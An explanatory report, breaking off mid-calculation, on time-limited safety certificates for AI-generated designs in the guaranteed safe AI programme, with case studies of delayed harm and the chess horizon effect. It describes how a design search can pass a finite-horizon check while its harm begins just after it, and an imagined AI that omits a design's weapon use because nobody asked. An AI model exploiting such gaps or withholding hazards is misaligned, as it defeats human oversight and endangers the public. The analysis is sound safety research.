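# Time-limited safety checks and the delayed harms of designed artifacts

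## What does a time-limited safety check of a design establish?

A time-limited safety check is a proof or test that something built from a design does no harm during a fixed period and under stated conditions. Engineers have long run such checks on materials, medicines and machines. They matter in AI safety because researchers have proposed asking very capable AI systems for designs of materials, devices, programs, chemicals or organisms. The AI would return each design with a certificate, meaning a proof or other evidence that a machine can check. Anything built from the design is an artifact.

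People check the certificate because they cannot judge the design. A water engineer, for example, may have no idea why an AI system picked one polymer out of millions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a proof is hard to find but far easier to check, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. Nobody then has to understand the design or even the proof, but someone does have to understand the statement that the proof establishes. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann expects trust to concentrate there, in the specifications and the assumptions around them, as machines take over the search for proofs.

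### Testing for harm without listing the harms

Nobody can list in advance every way an unfamiliar design might hurt someone. A generic harm predicate is meant to get around this problem. It is a formal test for harm that applies to any design, whatever its purpose, such as whether the design releases a toxin above a set limit. A plastic may shed a toxin because of heat, abrasion, microbes or a badly mixed batch, but the predicate depends only on what ends up in the water. The outcomes people most want to avoid may be few enough to list.

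The post *Safety first* credits David Dalrymple, a lead drafter of the 2024 proposal, with the example that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect a listener's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Dalrymple's general version, the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", is that people can find a set of understandable features of finite trajectories (stretches of modelled history with an end) that are enough to check for safety. Each feature scores zero or below, and if all the scores are near zero, humanity is very likely to survive. The hypothesis also requires that such scores be achievable in practice.

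A design that passes a safety check for a finite period may not be safe for longer. According to *Safety first*, Dalrymple is optimistic about rules that keep people safe for a few weeks, until something better turns up, but relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky. The decibel example has the same weakness, because hearing damage depends on how long the exposure lasts as well as how loud the sound is. A limit that protects a concert-goer for an evening may not protect someone who hears the same sound all day for forty years.

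Two refinements make generic predicates more usable. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" predicates, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety, so they reject some harmless designs in order to reject the harmful ones. Ammann suggests bounding the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, so that a tank lining would not fail the check because of lead that was already in the mains water.

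### The claim in symbols

Write x(t, e) for the state of the artifact and its surroundings at time t under condition e. A world model, which is a mathematical description of both, supplies these states. Let H be the harm predicate. Let E be the scope, the set of conditions, inputs, places and numbers of copies that the check covers, and let T be the verification horizon, the length of modelled time. The certificate proves this:

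*for every e in E and every t with 0 ≤ t ≤ T: not H(x(t, e))*

In words, whichever of the covered conditions holds, the artifact is in no harmful state at any time up to the horizon.

A time-limited safety check based on a proof establishes much more than a test does. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis of the ARIA programme, objects that standard AI evaluations test a model on a finite set of questions, so a clean result gives very little confidence about questions outside the set. He wants a guarantee that holds across an infinite family of starting conditions. A proof can provide this, for example by covering every water temperature between 5 and 25 °C, whereas a laboratory can test only a few.

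The people who will live with the artifact want more still. They want "not H" under every condition the thing will ever meet, for as long as it exists. If the certificate is valid and the world model is right, a violation of H can escape the check in only two ways: t is later than T, or e lies outside E. (If the world model is wrong, harm can of course turn up inside both limits.)

An invented example makes this concrete. A water company asks an AI system for a liner for drinking-water tanks. The system returns a recipe for a polymer coating, with a certificate that for one simulated year at 20 °C the liner leaches less than a set limit of every substance on a regulator's list. The proof checker accepts it. The certificate leaves all of the following open:

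- day 366 and every day after it, although the company means to leave the liner in place for thirty years
- a rooftop tank that reaches 35 °C in summer
- water with more chlorine in it than the model assumed, or the detergent that a maintenance crew uses
- a liner that a ladder has scratched
- ten thousand lined tanks that all drain into one river
- the old liner, once a contractor has stripped it out and buried or burned it

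Every item on that list is explained by time or scope. H itself can also be incomplete, because a generic predicate saves people from listing causes, but they still have to list the outcomes. If the liner forms a new compound as it breaks down, and that compound isn't on the regulator's list, the water can be dangerous at 20 °C in the first month without violating the predicate.

The certificate also omits the margin by which a design passes. Suppose that with one liner, the concentration of an additive rises steadily from zero to 90 per cent of the limit over the 365 days. At that rate it crosses the limit on day 406, less than six weeks after the horizon. With a second liner, the concentration levels off at a tenth of the limit. Both liners satisfy the formula and get the same certificate, because H is a yes-or-no test. An engineer can tell the two apart from the simulated curves, which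 is a good reason to ask for the curves as well as the proof.

### Why no clean run proves "never"

Running the simulation for longer without seeing harm strengthens the claim that the design is safe. But no run, however long, can establish that the design will never cause harm, because a harmless run does not logically rule out harm after it ends.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" does not happen. If the bad thing does happen, it happens within a finite number of states, and nothing later can undo it. Formally, they call P a safety property if, for every sequence σ outside P, there is some finite number i such that no continuation of the first i states of σ lies in P.

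A violation cannot be "undone" here in the sense that it remains part of the run's history. If the tank water exceeds the limit for one day in March, the run has violated the property, however clean the water is in April. The definition also requires an identifiable point at which the bad thing occurs, so "the water slowly gets worse" cannot serve as a harm predicate until someone specifies a concentration limit.

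"The liner never exceeds the limit" is a safety property, so a single day over the limit refutes it permanently. No finite record can confirm it, because any clean run of n days could be followed by a day with too much of the additive in the water. That longer sequence would match everything observed in the first n days and still violate the property.

For the time-limited claim, by contrast, let Bₙ be the set of runs with no harm in their first n states. Those n states determine whether a run belongs to Bₙ, so a bounded check can end. The runs in which harm never occurs form the intersection of B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on. A longer horizon gives a smaller set and a stronger claim, but no Bₙ equals the intersection as long as a harmful state could still come next.

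The same asymmetry appears in the automaton that Alpern and Schneider (1986) describe in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*. It reads a run one state at a time and rejects the run when it reaches a state for which it has no transition. This is the only kind of rejection needed for any safety property that such automata can express. If the bad thing happens, the automaton rejects the run at a definite moment, but there is no corresponding moment at which it can confirm that the bad thing will never happen.

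No finite record can refute a liveness property, which requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. A liner that is intact after fifty years may still decay in the fifty-first, so its record does not refute "The liner eventually decays into harmless residue." Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and some promises about artifacts divide easily this way. "It stays harmless until it has fully decayed" combines the safety property that no harm comes before the decay with the liveness property that the decay does come. A one-year check can catch an early breach of the safety property, but it can neither confirm nor refute a decay that has no deadline.

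It can still be possible to prove that a harm will never occur. The argument assumes that any state can follow any other, but in real polymers only some states can follow a given state. Facts about how each state leads to the next can therefore rule out a harmful continuation. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties rest on invariance, meaning something true at the start that every step preserves. A simulated year without harm does not by itself provide such a proof.

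### Guaranteed safe AI and its third criterion

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the fullest account of the programme that produces certificates of this sort. It uses "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider do, to mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour. In its architecture, a world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system, or its output, meets the specification relative to the world model.

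The paper's appendix states this mathematically. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the system's rule for acting) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. When a question-answering AI hands over the liner recipe, that is its action, and everything the liner does afterwards falls under the world model.

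Definition 3.1 in the main text sets three criteria. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability. The world model should cover "all potential future effects" of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If feasible, it should do so with conservative overapproximation, meaning that it allows for at least everything that could really happen.

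Whether the third criterion disqualifies the liner's certificate depends on which effects count as "relevant". On a plain reading it does, because the liner will have effects in its second year and a model that stops at day 365 omits them. But if the company specifies only that no listed substance exceeds its limit during the first year, later effects are irrelevant to the specification and the one-year model is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues accept specifications with an end date. They work through an example with a fixed number of steps, and they suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The criterion therefore seems to permit a one-year certificate for a one-year claim, but not for a claim with no time limit. The formal version in the appendix does not settle the question, because it contains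 no counterpart to the third criterion.

The paper also grades world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales by how much safety each would provide. A verifier reaches level 9 out of 10 if it gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 if it gives a proof concise enough for people to read and check. None of the scales measures the length of time covered, so the liner's certificate could score at or near the top for verification while covering a thirtieth of the liner's working life.

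The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that critics demand too much of models, because a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees, for example, is right as long as the temperature stays below 50. Inexact models help a great deal in extending a proof to a wider range of conditions. The liner's designers could replace "20 °C" with "anything from 0 to 50 °C" and prove the limit for the whole range, if it holds there. Such models help less in extending a proof over time, since a modeller who allows for every slow process that might occur over thirty years may well end up with a model in which nothing is provably safe.

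The same post responds to Andrew Dickson's objection that the approach could at best yield guarantees over short periods. It concedes that how long the guarantees can last is an open question, but replies that short ones could still be very useful because operators can verify a system again before each new period. This is a fair answer for an AI controller that someone can switch off, but it works badly for designs. A company can re-verify its liner every year, but if the check fails in year six, water has already been running over the liner in the tanks since year one.

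### Where the work stands in 2026

ARIA's £59 million programme, a major attempt to build the proposal, has moved away from physical systems. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple described a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would check proof certificates before letting an autonomous system act, and he hoped for demonstrations in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. ARIA then halted its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would arrive by default. Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, reports that the £18 million set aside for the team went into the mathematical toolkit instead. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is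 less likely than it was.

ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software acts on physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The shift makes sense for a first demonstration because code does not corrode and its world model can often leave out physical conditions such as weather. Ammann still wants to reach physical systems as the tools mature, and her list of possible applications includes cryptographic libraries, medical-device controllers and vaccine supply chains. It does not include the design of a new material, chemical or organism. The 2024 paper came closer. It sketched a "bioengineering agent" that would verify whether a genetic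 sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound, but it did not specify how long the bound should hold.

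## How can a design cause harm after its check has ended?

An artifact that passes an honest check can still cause harm later. It may wear out, or an error may build up inside it. Small releases from millions of copies may add up. The artifact may evolve if it is alive, or meet a condition that nobody thought to include in the check. Many of these harms are latent effects, meaning that their cause is in the design at the time of the check but they appear only later or under other conditions.

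The five routes overlap in practice, but this report distinguishes them because they call for different changes to the check. For example, a longer simulation would expose some of these harms but not others.

### Degradation: an alloy that cracked in clean water

The steam generators of a pressurised water reactor contain thousands of thin metal tubes. Hot water from the reactor core flows through the tubes and boils separate water outside them, so a cracked tube lets radioactive water leak into the water outside. For decades, designers made many of these tubes from Alloy 600 (Inconel 600), which is about three-quarters nickel.

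The alloy turned out to be prone to stress-corrosion cracking, which requires both tension in the metal and a corrosive environment. Bending or welding leaves a tube under tension. Hot water then attacks the boundaries between the metal's crystal grains for months or years before a crack forms, a delay corrosion scientists call the incubation period. The crack then grows along those boundaries, leaving less metal to carry the load. If the load stays constant, the stress on the remaining metal rises and the crack grows faster. An old tube may therefore be more likely to fail in the next month than a new one, which reliability engineers call a rising hazard rate.

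Henry Coriou's group at the French atomic energy commission discovered the problem at the end of the 1950s. Coriou, Grall and colleagues (1960), in *Stress corrosion cracking of Inconel in high temperature water*, describe stressing samples in water at 350 °C slightly beyond the point where the metal would spring back. Within three months the samples could suffer serious damage along the grain boundaries, up to complete rupture.

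The group later ran longer tests. Aamodt (1984), in *Joint Intervenors Response to Licensee's Second Set of Interrogatories*, a filing in a dispute over the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, reproduced a review of them by Blanchet, Coriou and colleagues. The French team had bent metal sheets one millimetre thick to a permanent deformation of 0.5 per cent and left them in purified, almost oxygen-free water at 350 °C. Alloy 600 cracked between six and nine months into the test. Alloys with 10, 35 or 45 per cent nickel had no cracks after ten months. A laboratory that stopped the same test after six months would have found no cracks in Alloy 600.

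In Inconel X-750, a stronger alloy with the same base composition, the time to failure rose sharply as the team reduced the load. They saw no sign of a load below which the alloy would never crack, and it cracked at 0.4 times the yield stress (the stress at which a metal starts to deform permanently). A steam generator runs cooler than 350 °C, and its tubes may carry less stress than the bent samples did, so incubation in a real plant could easily last longer than a laboratory test.

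Other engineers doubted that the result applied to reactors. Alloy 600 doesn't crack in boiling magnesium chloride, which engineers commonly used as a harsh test. Feron, Guerre and Martin (2020), in *Stress corrosion cracking of Ni-base alloys in pressurized water reactors*, judge that Coriou's hot water was closer to reactor conditions, but note that the industry still used the alloy extensively until the 1980s. Pinard Legry (2016), in *The saga of Alloy 600 at the Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique*, describes parallel tests in the United States and contradictory results. Researchers at INCO, the alloy's manufacturer, spent much of the 1960s looking unsuccessfully for an impurity that would explain the cracks in the French tests.

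The doubters had a better case than hindsight suggests. The French team thought that batches with the same nominal composition could behave differently. Heat treatment also mattered a great deal. Commercial samples that the team had held at 700 °C for an hour had no cracks after 10,000 hours (nearly fourteen months). Two careful laboratories could have reached opposite conclusions, especially if one stopped testing during the incubation period. The French review predicted that the alloy's behaviour in service would vary widely and urged "the greatest prudence" in using it.

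Weeks (1976) reported leaks in the tubes of operating reactors, some from stress-corrosion cracking and some from general wasting of the metal. The attack started on the outside of the tubes, where poor circulation and high heat let impurities concentrate. Because Coriou's samples had cracked in clean water, these leaks only partly vindicated him. But reactor-side water has since cracked Alloy 600 as well. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe such cracks in thick components that many American plants still use, and say the stage before a crack starts takes up most of a component's life.

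Plant owners plugged leaking tubes and in many cases replaced whole steam generators early. Designers moved to Alloys 690 and 800, which contain more chromium and have performed well so far. Feron and colleagues leave open whether the newer alloys are immune or just take decades to start cracking. Staehle (2006) warns in *Serious Concerns and Actions for Mitigating Future Degradation in Modern Steam Generators* that the events that must precede a crack might take decades. If so, twenty years without cracks may be equivalent to the first six months in Coriou's laboratory.

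A simulation would have helped only if its world model had included the cracking. Scientists still have not fully settled the mechanism. The review in Aamodt's filing proposed a role for sulphur compounds at the grain boundaries. In *Internal Oxidation as a Mechanism for Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, Gendron, Scott and colleagues argue for oxidation inside the metal, and Feron and colleagues think that both oxidation and hydrogen may be involved. A modeller who trusted the magnesium chloride result would have left out stress-corrosion cracking, so even a thirty-year run of the model would not have shown it.

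### Accumulation in one unit: the Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot air-defence battery guarding the nearby air base never tried to intercept the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traces the failure to a small arithmetical error that grew while the system stayed on.

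After the Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar system then processes signals only from that region, called the range gate. If the computer puts the gate in the wrong place, the system filters out the real missile.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the software had to convert that count into seconds. Multiplying by 0.1 looks harmless, but 0.1 has no finite binary form. It is 0.0001100110011…, and the pattern repeats for ever. The computer's registers held 24 bits. If one bit is for the sign, 23 binary places remain for the fraction. The exact value and the stored value are then:

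*0.1 = 838,860.8 / 2²³*

*stored value = 838,860 / 2²³*

The difference is 0.8 / 2²³, or about 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ seconds for every tick of the clock. There are ten ticks in a second, so 100 hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million of them. The total error is:

*3,600,000 × 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ s ≈ 0.34 s*

GAO doesn't print the stored digits, but this calculation reproduces the clock errors that it lists. It also gives the distance by which each error moved the range gate:

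| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials said the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours. By 100 hours the shift was five times as large.

The designers expected the Patriot to run for only a few hours at a time, and the system would have appeared accurate in a test of that length. They built it to move often so that an enemy couldn't locate it, and to shoot at aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. In the Gulf, the Army put batteries in permanent positions, left them running, and used them against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. The gate's shift for a given clock error is proportional to the target's speed. With a gate of the same size, the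 system could have tracked a Mach 2 target for about 50 hours, compared with 20 for a Scud.

The Army was warned on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Because the error grows in proportion to running time, one multiplication would have given the 20-hour limit, but officials didn't do it. They assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. American commanders had also decided against attaching data recorders because they feared these might shut the system down. Officials released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

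The Patriot resembles the tank liner whose additive slowly approaches the limit all year. Both pass a short check, but anyone who plotted the error or the concentration against time and extended the line would see the problem. Some accumulating faults show no such trend. A counter that overflows may work perfectly until the tick that takes it past the largest number it can store.

### Accumulation over many units: chlorofluorocarbons

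Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they evaporate easily and react with almost nothing. They were harmless near the refrigerator. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. S. Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs after they leak.

Its inertness is the start of the trouble. In the lower atmosphere CFCs don't dissolve much in rain, and they barely react with the chemicals that clean other gases out of the air. Sunlight at that height lacks the short ultraviolet wavelengths that could break them apart. So the molecules stay in the air and slowly mix upwards, until at 20 to 40 kilometres they meet ultraviolet light that splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

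*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom. This turns one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules and leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can start again. A reaction with methane can lock the chlorine up for a while as hydrogen chloride, but another reaction sets it free. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so losing ozone exposes people and other living things on the ground to more of it.

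Most of the delay is the time the gases take to reach the altitudes where they break down. Molina and Rowland estimated that the two main CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, but their estimate of the breakdown rate at 30 kilometres implies that a molecule of one of them, CFCl₃, would last about 39 days there on average. World production in 1972 was about 0.8 million tonnes, and the atmosphere then held only about five years' worth of production at that rate. If releases continued at the same rate, concentrations would rise to between 10 and 30 times their level at the time. The two chemists also warned that any effect on ozone would probably intensify for some time after people first observed it, and that recovery could take as long as the gases' lifetimes even if emissions fell.

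No safety test in a kitchen, however long, could have found the ozone loss caused by CFCs, because the harm happens tens of kilometres overhead. Modelling the stratosphere as well wouldn't have been enough. If a refrigerator holds 200 grams of CFC, the amount produced in 1972 would have filled four billion of them. A model that followed one refrigerator's gas into the stratosphere for 150 years would therefore have shown an ozone loss far too small to measure, and the refrigerator would have passed any workable limit on harm per unit. Extending the check over many decades would have been useful only if it covered both the stratosphere and the number of units made.

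Molina and Rowland found the danger by calculation before anyone had measured the damage, which is encouraging for model-based checks. But their model had gaps, and they wrote that scientists knew essentially nothing about possible reactions between chlorine and particles in the stratosphere. Later research showed that reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles are central to the ozone hole over Antarctica, where a British team reported large losses in 1985. *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), a commentary on the two chemists' work, records an international convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and an agreement to control CFC emissions in September 1987. That agreement came thirteen years after the calculation, and the CFCs already in the air would take decades to clear.

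### Evolution: gene circuits that stop working

A living artifact copies itself, and the copies vary. Synthetic biologists build "gene circuits", sets of DNA parts that make a cell do something new, such as glow when a certain chemical is present. These circuits often stop working after enough generations.

Byrom and Darlington (2025), in *Genetic controllers for enhancing the evolutionary longevity of synthetic gene circuits*, explain how a population of engineered cells can lose its working circuits. A circuit uses up ribosomes (the cell's protein factories) and amino acids that would otherwise go into growth, so engineered cells divide more slowly. Each division can also introduce a copying error. Some errors break the circuit, which frees those resources for growth. The descendants of a cell with a broken circuit therefore multiply faster than their neighbours and eventually make up almost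 the whole population.

A short calculation shows why the loss can escape a brief test. Suppose that one cell in a million has a broken circuit at the start, and that the broken cells grow 20 per cent faster, in the sense that their ratio to working cells rises by a factor of 1.2 in each generation. Ignore new mutations. After n generations the ratio r and the broken cells' share of the population are:

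*r = 10⁻⁶ × 1.2ⁿ*

*share = r / (1 + r)*

At generation 20, broken cells make up about 0.004 per cent of the population. At generation 50 they make up about 0.9 per cent, and the culture works almost as well as it did on the first day. They reach half the population at around generation 76 and about 99 per cent by generation 100. If the culture goes through ten generations a day, a five-day test would miss almost all of the failure that a ten-day test would detect.

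Real circuits can fail much sooner. In *Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits*, Sleight, Bartley and colleagues (2010) grew *E. coli* carrying circuits that made a fluorescent protein. They followed nine separate populations for each circuit, at about ten generations a day. One circuit lost half its output in about 7 generations and all of it by generation 20. The same deletion between two identical stretches of DNA caused the loss in all nine populations. The team thinks this deletion happens so often that mutants take over quickly, so assuming that mutants start as one in a million cells is probably far too low for this circuit.

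The result depended heavily on the test conditions. When the team left out the chemical that switches the circuit on, the populations kept about half their function even after 300 generations. An idle circuit puts little burden on the cell, so cells that break it gain little advantage. A developer who grew the bacteria with the circuit off would have greatly overestimated how long it lasts in use.

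Sleight and colleagues stretched the half-life to about 125 generations by removing the repeated DNA and lowering the output to about a quarter. They also built an antibiotic-resistance gene into a different circuit and grew the cells with the antibiotic, so that cells might die if the circuit broke. The half-life was 78 generations with the antibiotic and 71 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Another circuit lost half its output in about 42 generations, although sequencing found no mutation in the circuit in any of the nine populations. The team attributes that decline to unknown mutations in the bacterial chromosome, so inspecting only the designed DNA would have missed the problem.

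Newer work makes a circuit's lifetime a design goal. Byrom and Darlington simulated feedback controllers that adjust a circuit's activity, and their proposed designs more than tripled its half-life. They caution that with existing methods, "evolution is never entirely mitigated". Gallup and Steel (2026), in *Generative design of synthetic gene circuits for functional and evolutionary properties*, trained a machine-learning model on simulated circuits of three interacting RNA molecules. A user can request a circuit with both a given response and stability against mutation. The results come from simulations, but they suggest that a specification could include how many generations a design should last.

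Losing a glow harms nobody, but it is dangerous for a microbe to lose a function people rely on, such as breaking down a poison in a water supply. The microbes would still be there, growing better than before. A certificate for the designed DNA would still be valid, but almost none of the living cells would carry that DNA.

### Trigger: the generator that nobody asked about

Some designs are harmless until someone does a particular thing to them. In John Wentworth's post *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, someone asks "GPT-N", an imagined future AI language model, to design a cheap fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The design works. The user puts the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power. But the design is also easy to turn into a bomb. The AI system had no reason to mention this because the user never asked about it. Other people eventually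 work it out, and by then nobody can withdraw the plans.

A safety certificate could correctly prove that this generator will not explode or leak dangerous radiation for a thousand years if people build and run it as instructed. The harm requires somebody to rebuild the generator as a weapon, which the certificate never covered.

Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on a person asking the right questions. AI is most valuable on problems that are too complicated for people, which are also the problems where people are least likely to know what to ask. One commenter objected that nothing is inherently safe, and that an argument about risk should show that the risk is reasonably large. Wentworth replied that it matters who has to handle the hazard. A designer who handles it has one chance to get it wrong, but if every user has to handle it, each use is another chance,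 and with enough users a mistake is almost certain.

In a later exchange, a critic asked whether AI had anything to do with the story, since a human inventor could spend years on the same generator, publish the plans and never think of bombs. Wentworth largely agreed, and said that the ability to notice subtle problems has to grow along with the ability to design things. The critic suggested ordinary remedies, such as training inventors to look for unexpected consequences and using red teams (people who try to find ways to cause harm), but doubted that humans or AI systems could ever solve the problem completely, since neither is omniscient. The problem is an old one, as the critic says, but it gets worse if AI systems produce designs faster than people can work out what else the designs could do.

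Another commenter called the scenario misuse, which could happen even if the AI system were perfectly aligned with human values. That matters for choosing a remedy, such as restricting access to the system, but the certificate doesn't cover the harm either way. According to a further comment, a truck driver has built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources, but home-made atomic bombs are not going off because a bomb-maker also needs the materials. This is a good reason not to treat every dangerous design as a catastrophe, but it has less force against Wentworth's generator, which is assumed to be cheap and already widely used.

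A trigger can be accidental, as it was with Alloy 600. In late 1981 operators found widespread leaks in the steam generator tubes of Three Mile Island Unit 1, the reactor next to the one that had melted down in 1979. *Evaluation of SCC Test Methods for Inconel 600 in Low-Temperature Aqueous Solutions* (1984) links the cracks to air and sodium thiosulfate that had contaminated the coolant, and to "sensitisation", a change at the grain boundaries that certain heat treatments cause. The French team had produced the same kind of change by holding their samples at 700 °C. It delayed cracking in hot, clean water, so more months of that test would only have made the sensitised metal look better.

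### What a longer horizon would catch

The Patriot error is the clearest case for a longer horizon T. A 100-hour simulation would have exposed it, provided that the model reproduced the computer's 24-bit arithmetic, because a clock simulated with exact arithmetic would never have drifted. A longer T would also have revealed the cracking of Alloy 600 in hot water, if engineers had tested real metal or included the incubation period in their model. A longer T is the natural remedy for other harms that develop slowly under steady conditions, such as some late effects of gene therapy.

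A check on a gene circuit needs more time and a wider scope. The extra time is only days in the worked example, but the check also has to cover mutant versions of the design and a population large enough to contain them. For CFCs, a longer run helps only if the model includes the stratosphere and the world's total production. A check of any length T would miss the converted fusion generator or the contaminated tubes unless its scope included the conversion or the contaminant.

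Extending a safety check to a longer period usually requires considering what else is likely to happen in the added years. Over thirty years, a tank liner will probably be exposed to a heatwave, a new cleaning product and careless work by a contractor. A thirty-year certificate based on a steady 20 °C would cover slow leaching but none of these events.

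## Does searching for designs that pass the check favour delayed harm?

Searching for designs can favour delayed harm whenever delaying the harm costs less than preventing it. An AI system searching for a design will often generate many candidates, discard those that fail the check, and keep the one that scores best on cost, strength or whatever else the customer wants. The check removes designs that do harm before the verification horizon T, but designs whose harm starts later remain candidates, and they will tend to score well if postponing the harm saves money.

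Suppose that in one recipe for the tank liner, an additive seeps through a barrier coat and exceeds the limit on day 300, so the recipe fails its one-year check. The designer could switch to a more expensive polymer that needs no additive, or could thicken the coat. The time a substance takes to diffuse through a layer grows roughly with the square of the thickness, so a coat about 10.5 per cent thicker delays the breach from day 300 to day 366. A search that minimises cost will stop there, because more coating would add cost without helping the recipe pass. The harm then begins one day after the horizon, although nobody intended to hide it. If the recipe had been drawn at random, the day its harm began would have been unrelated to T.

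A longer check can change this result. To pass a thirty-year check by thickening alone, the coat would have to be about six times as thick as the original, and using the more expensive polymer may then cost less overall.

### The horizon effect in computer chess

Chess programmers met this problem half a century ago. A program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so early programs looked ahead a fixed number of half-moves (single moves by one player) and then estimated which player was ahead, largely by counting pieces. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the resulting errors the "horizon effect". The program does not count a loss that falls beyond the last half-move it examines, so any move that delays the loss past that point appears to prevent it.

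The standard example comes from Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), and Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, retells it in modern notation. White has a bishop on a4 that Black's pawns are about to trap. A human player sees at once that the bishop is lost. The program looks three half-moves ahead:

- If the bishop retreats to b3, Black plays a pawn to c4 and traps it. The program sees the loss and looks for something better.
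- If White first pushes a pawn to e5, it attacks Black's knight. Black takes the pawn, and the bishop then retreats to b3. Those are the three half-moves, and the bishop is still on the board.

The second line loses a pawn without removing the threat, since Black can still play the pawn to c4. But that move is now the fourth half-move, beyond the program's search, so the program chooses this line. On its next turn the threat is within the search again, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay it further. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

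Programmers already had a partial remedy called quiescence search, in which the program continues past the last half-move, examining captures until the position is quiet. This prevents the crudest mistakes, such as taking a defended rook with the queen on the last half-move and counting the rook as a gain. It fails in the bishop example because the pawn move to c4 captures nothing, so the program wrongly treats the position as quiet. Another remedy was to extend any newly preferred line by two half-moves to see whether its advantage lasted. That exposes a threat one move away but can miss one that takes two moves. Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" could not deal with the problem adequately.

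He also suggested keeping a description of every undesirable effect the search had met and checking the final position for them. Something similar would be useful for designs. If the check has rejected a hundred liners because of one additive, an engineer should find out where that additive has gone in the liner that passes.

Modern chess engines handle most of the old examples correctly. Friedel gave one a thousandth of a second per move in a position that many early programs had got wrong, and it still won easily. But chess is unusually favourable, because the program has the exact rules and can look further ahead with more computing power. A polymer simulation may leave out the process that matters, just as a simulation of Alloy 600 would have left out the process that cracked it.

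Berliner also describes a "positive" version of the effect, in which a program takes an advantage too early. In one of his positions, White can prepare a pawn's promotion to a queen so that Black gets nothing for it. A program that searches three half-moves ahead instead pushes the pawn immediately and lets Black give up a knight for it, because the program assigns no value to a queen that arrives after the horizon.

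Plans with a fixed end date have a similar fault, because the plan that scores best lets assets deteriorate just before the end. Imagine a pump that needs a £1,000 service every year. If it misses one, it breaks down two years later, which costs £20,000. The cheapest ten-year plan pays for the service in years one to eight and skips it in years nine and ten, because the breakdown comes in year eleven, after the plan ends. The cheapest twenty-year plan skips the service in years nineteen and twenty instead.

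Planners can correct this by assigning a value to what is left at the end, in this case the condition of the pump. For the liner, the score could include how much additive remains in the polymer at day 365 and how fast it is moving. This works only if the model includes the damage. A model with no variable for incubating cracks would give a tube that is about to crack the same value as a sound one.

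### How strong can the effect be?

Suppose that an AI system generates 10,000 candidate liners, of which 100 are harmful. In 90 of these the harm begins before T, and the check rejects them. In the other ten it begins after T. So 9,910 designs pass, and if the company picks one of them at random, the chance that it is harmful is:

*10 / 9,910 ≈ 0.1 per cent*

But the company wants the best liner, so it picks the design with the highest score. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for the 9,900 harmless designs and 3 for the ten late-harm designs. The best harmless design will then typically score about 3.8, and the best late-harm design about 4.5.

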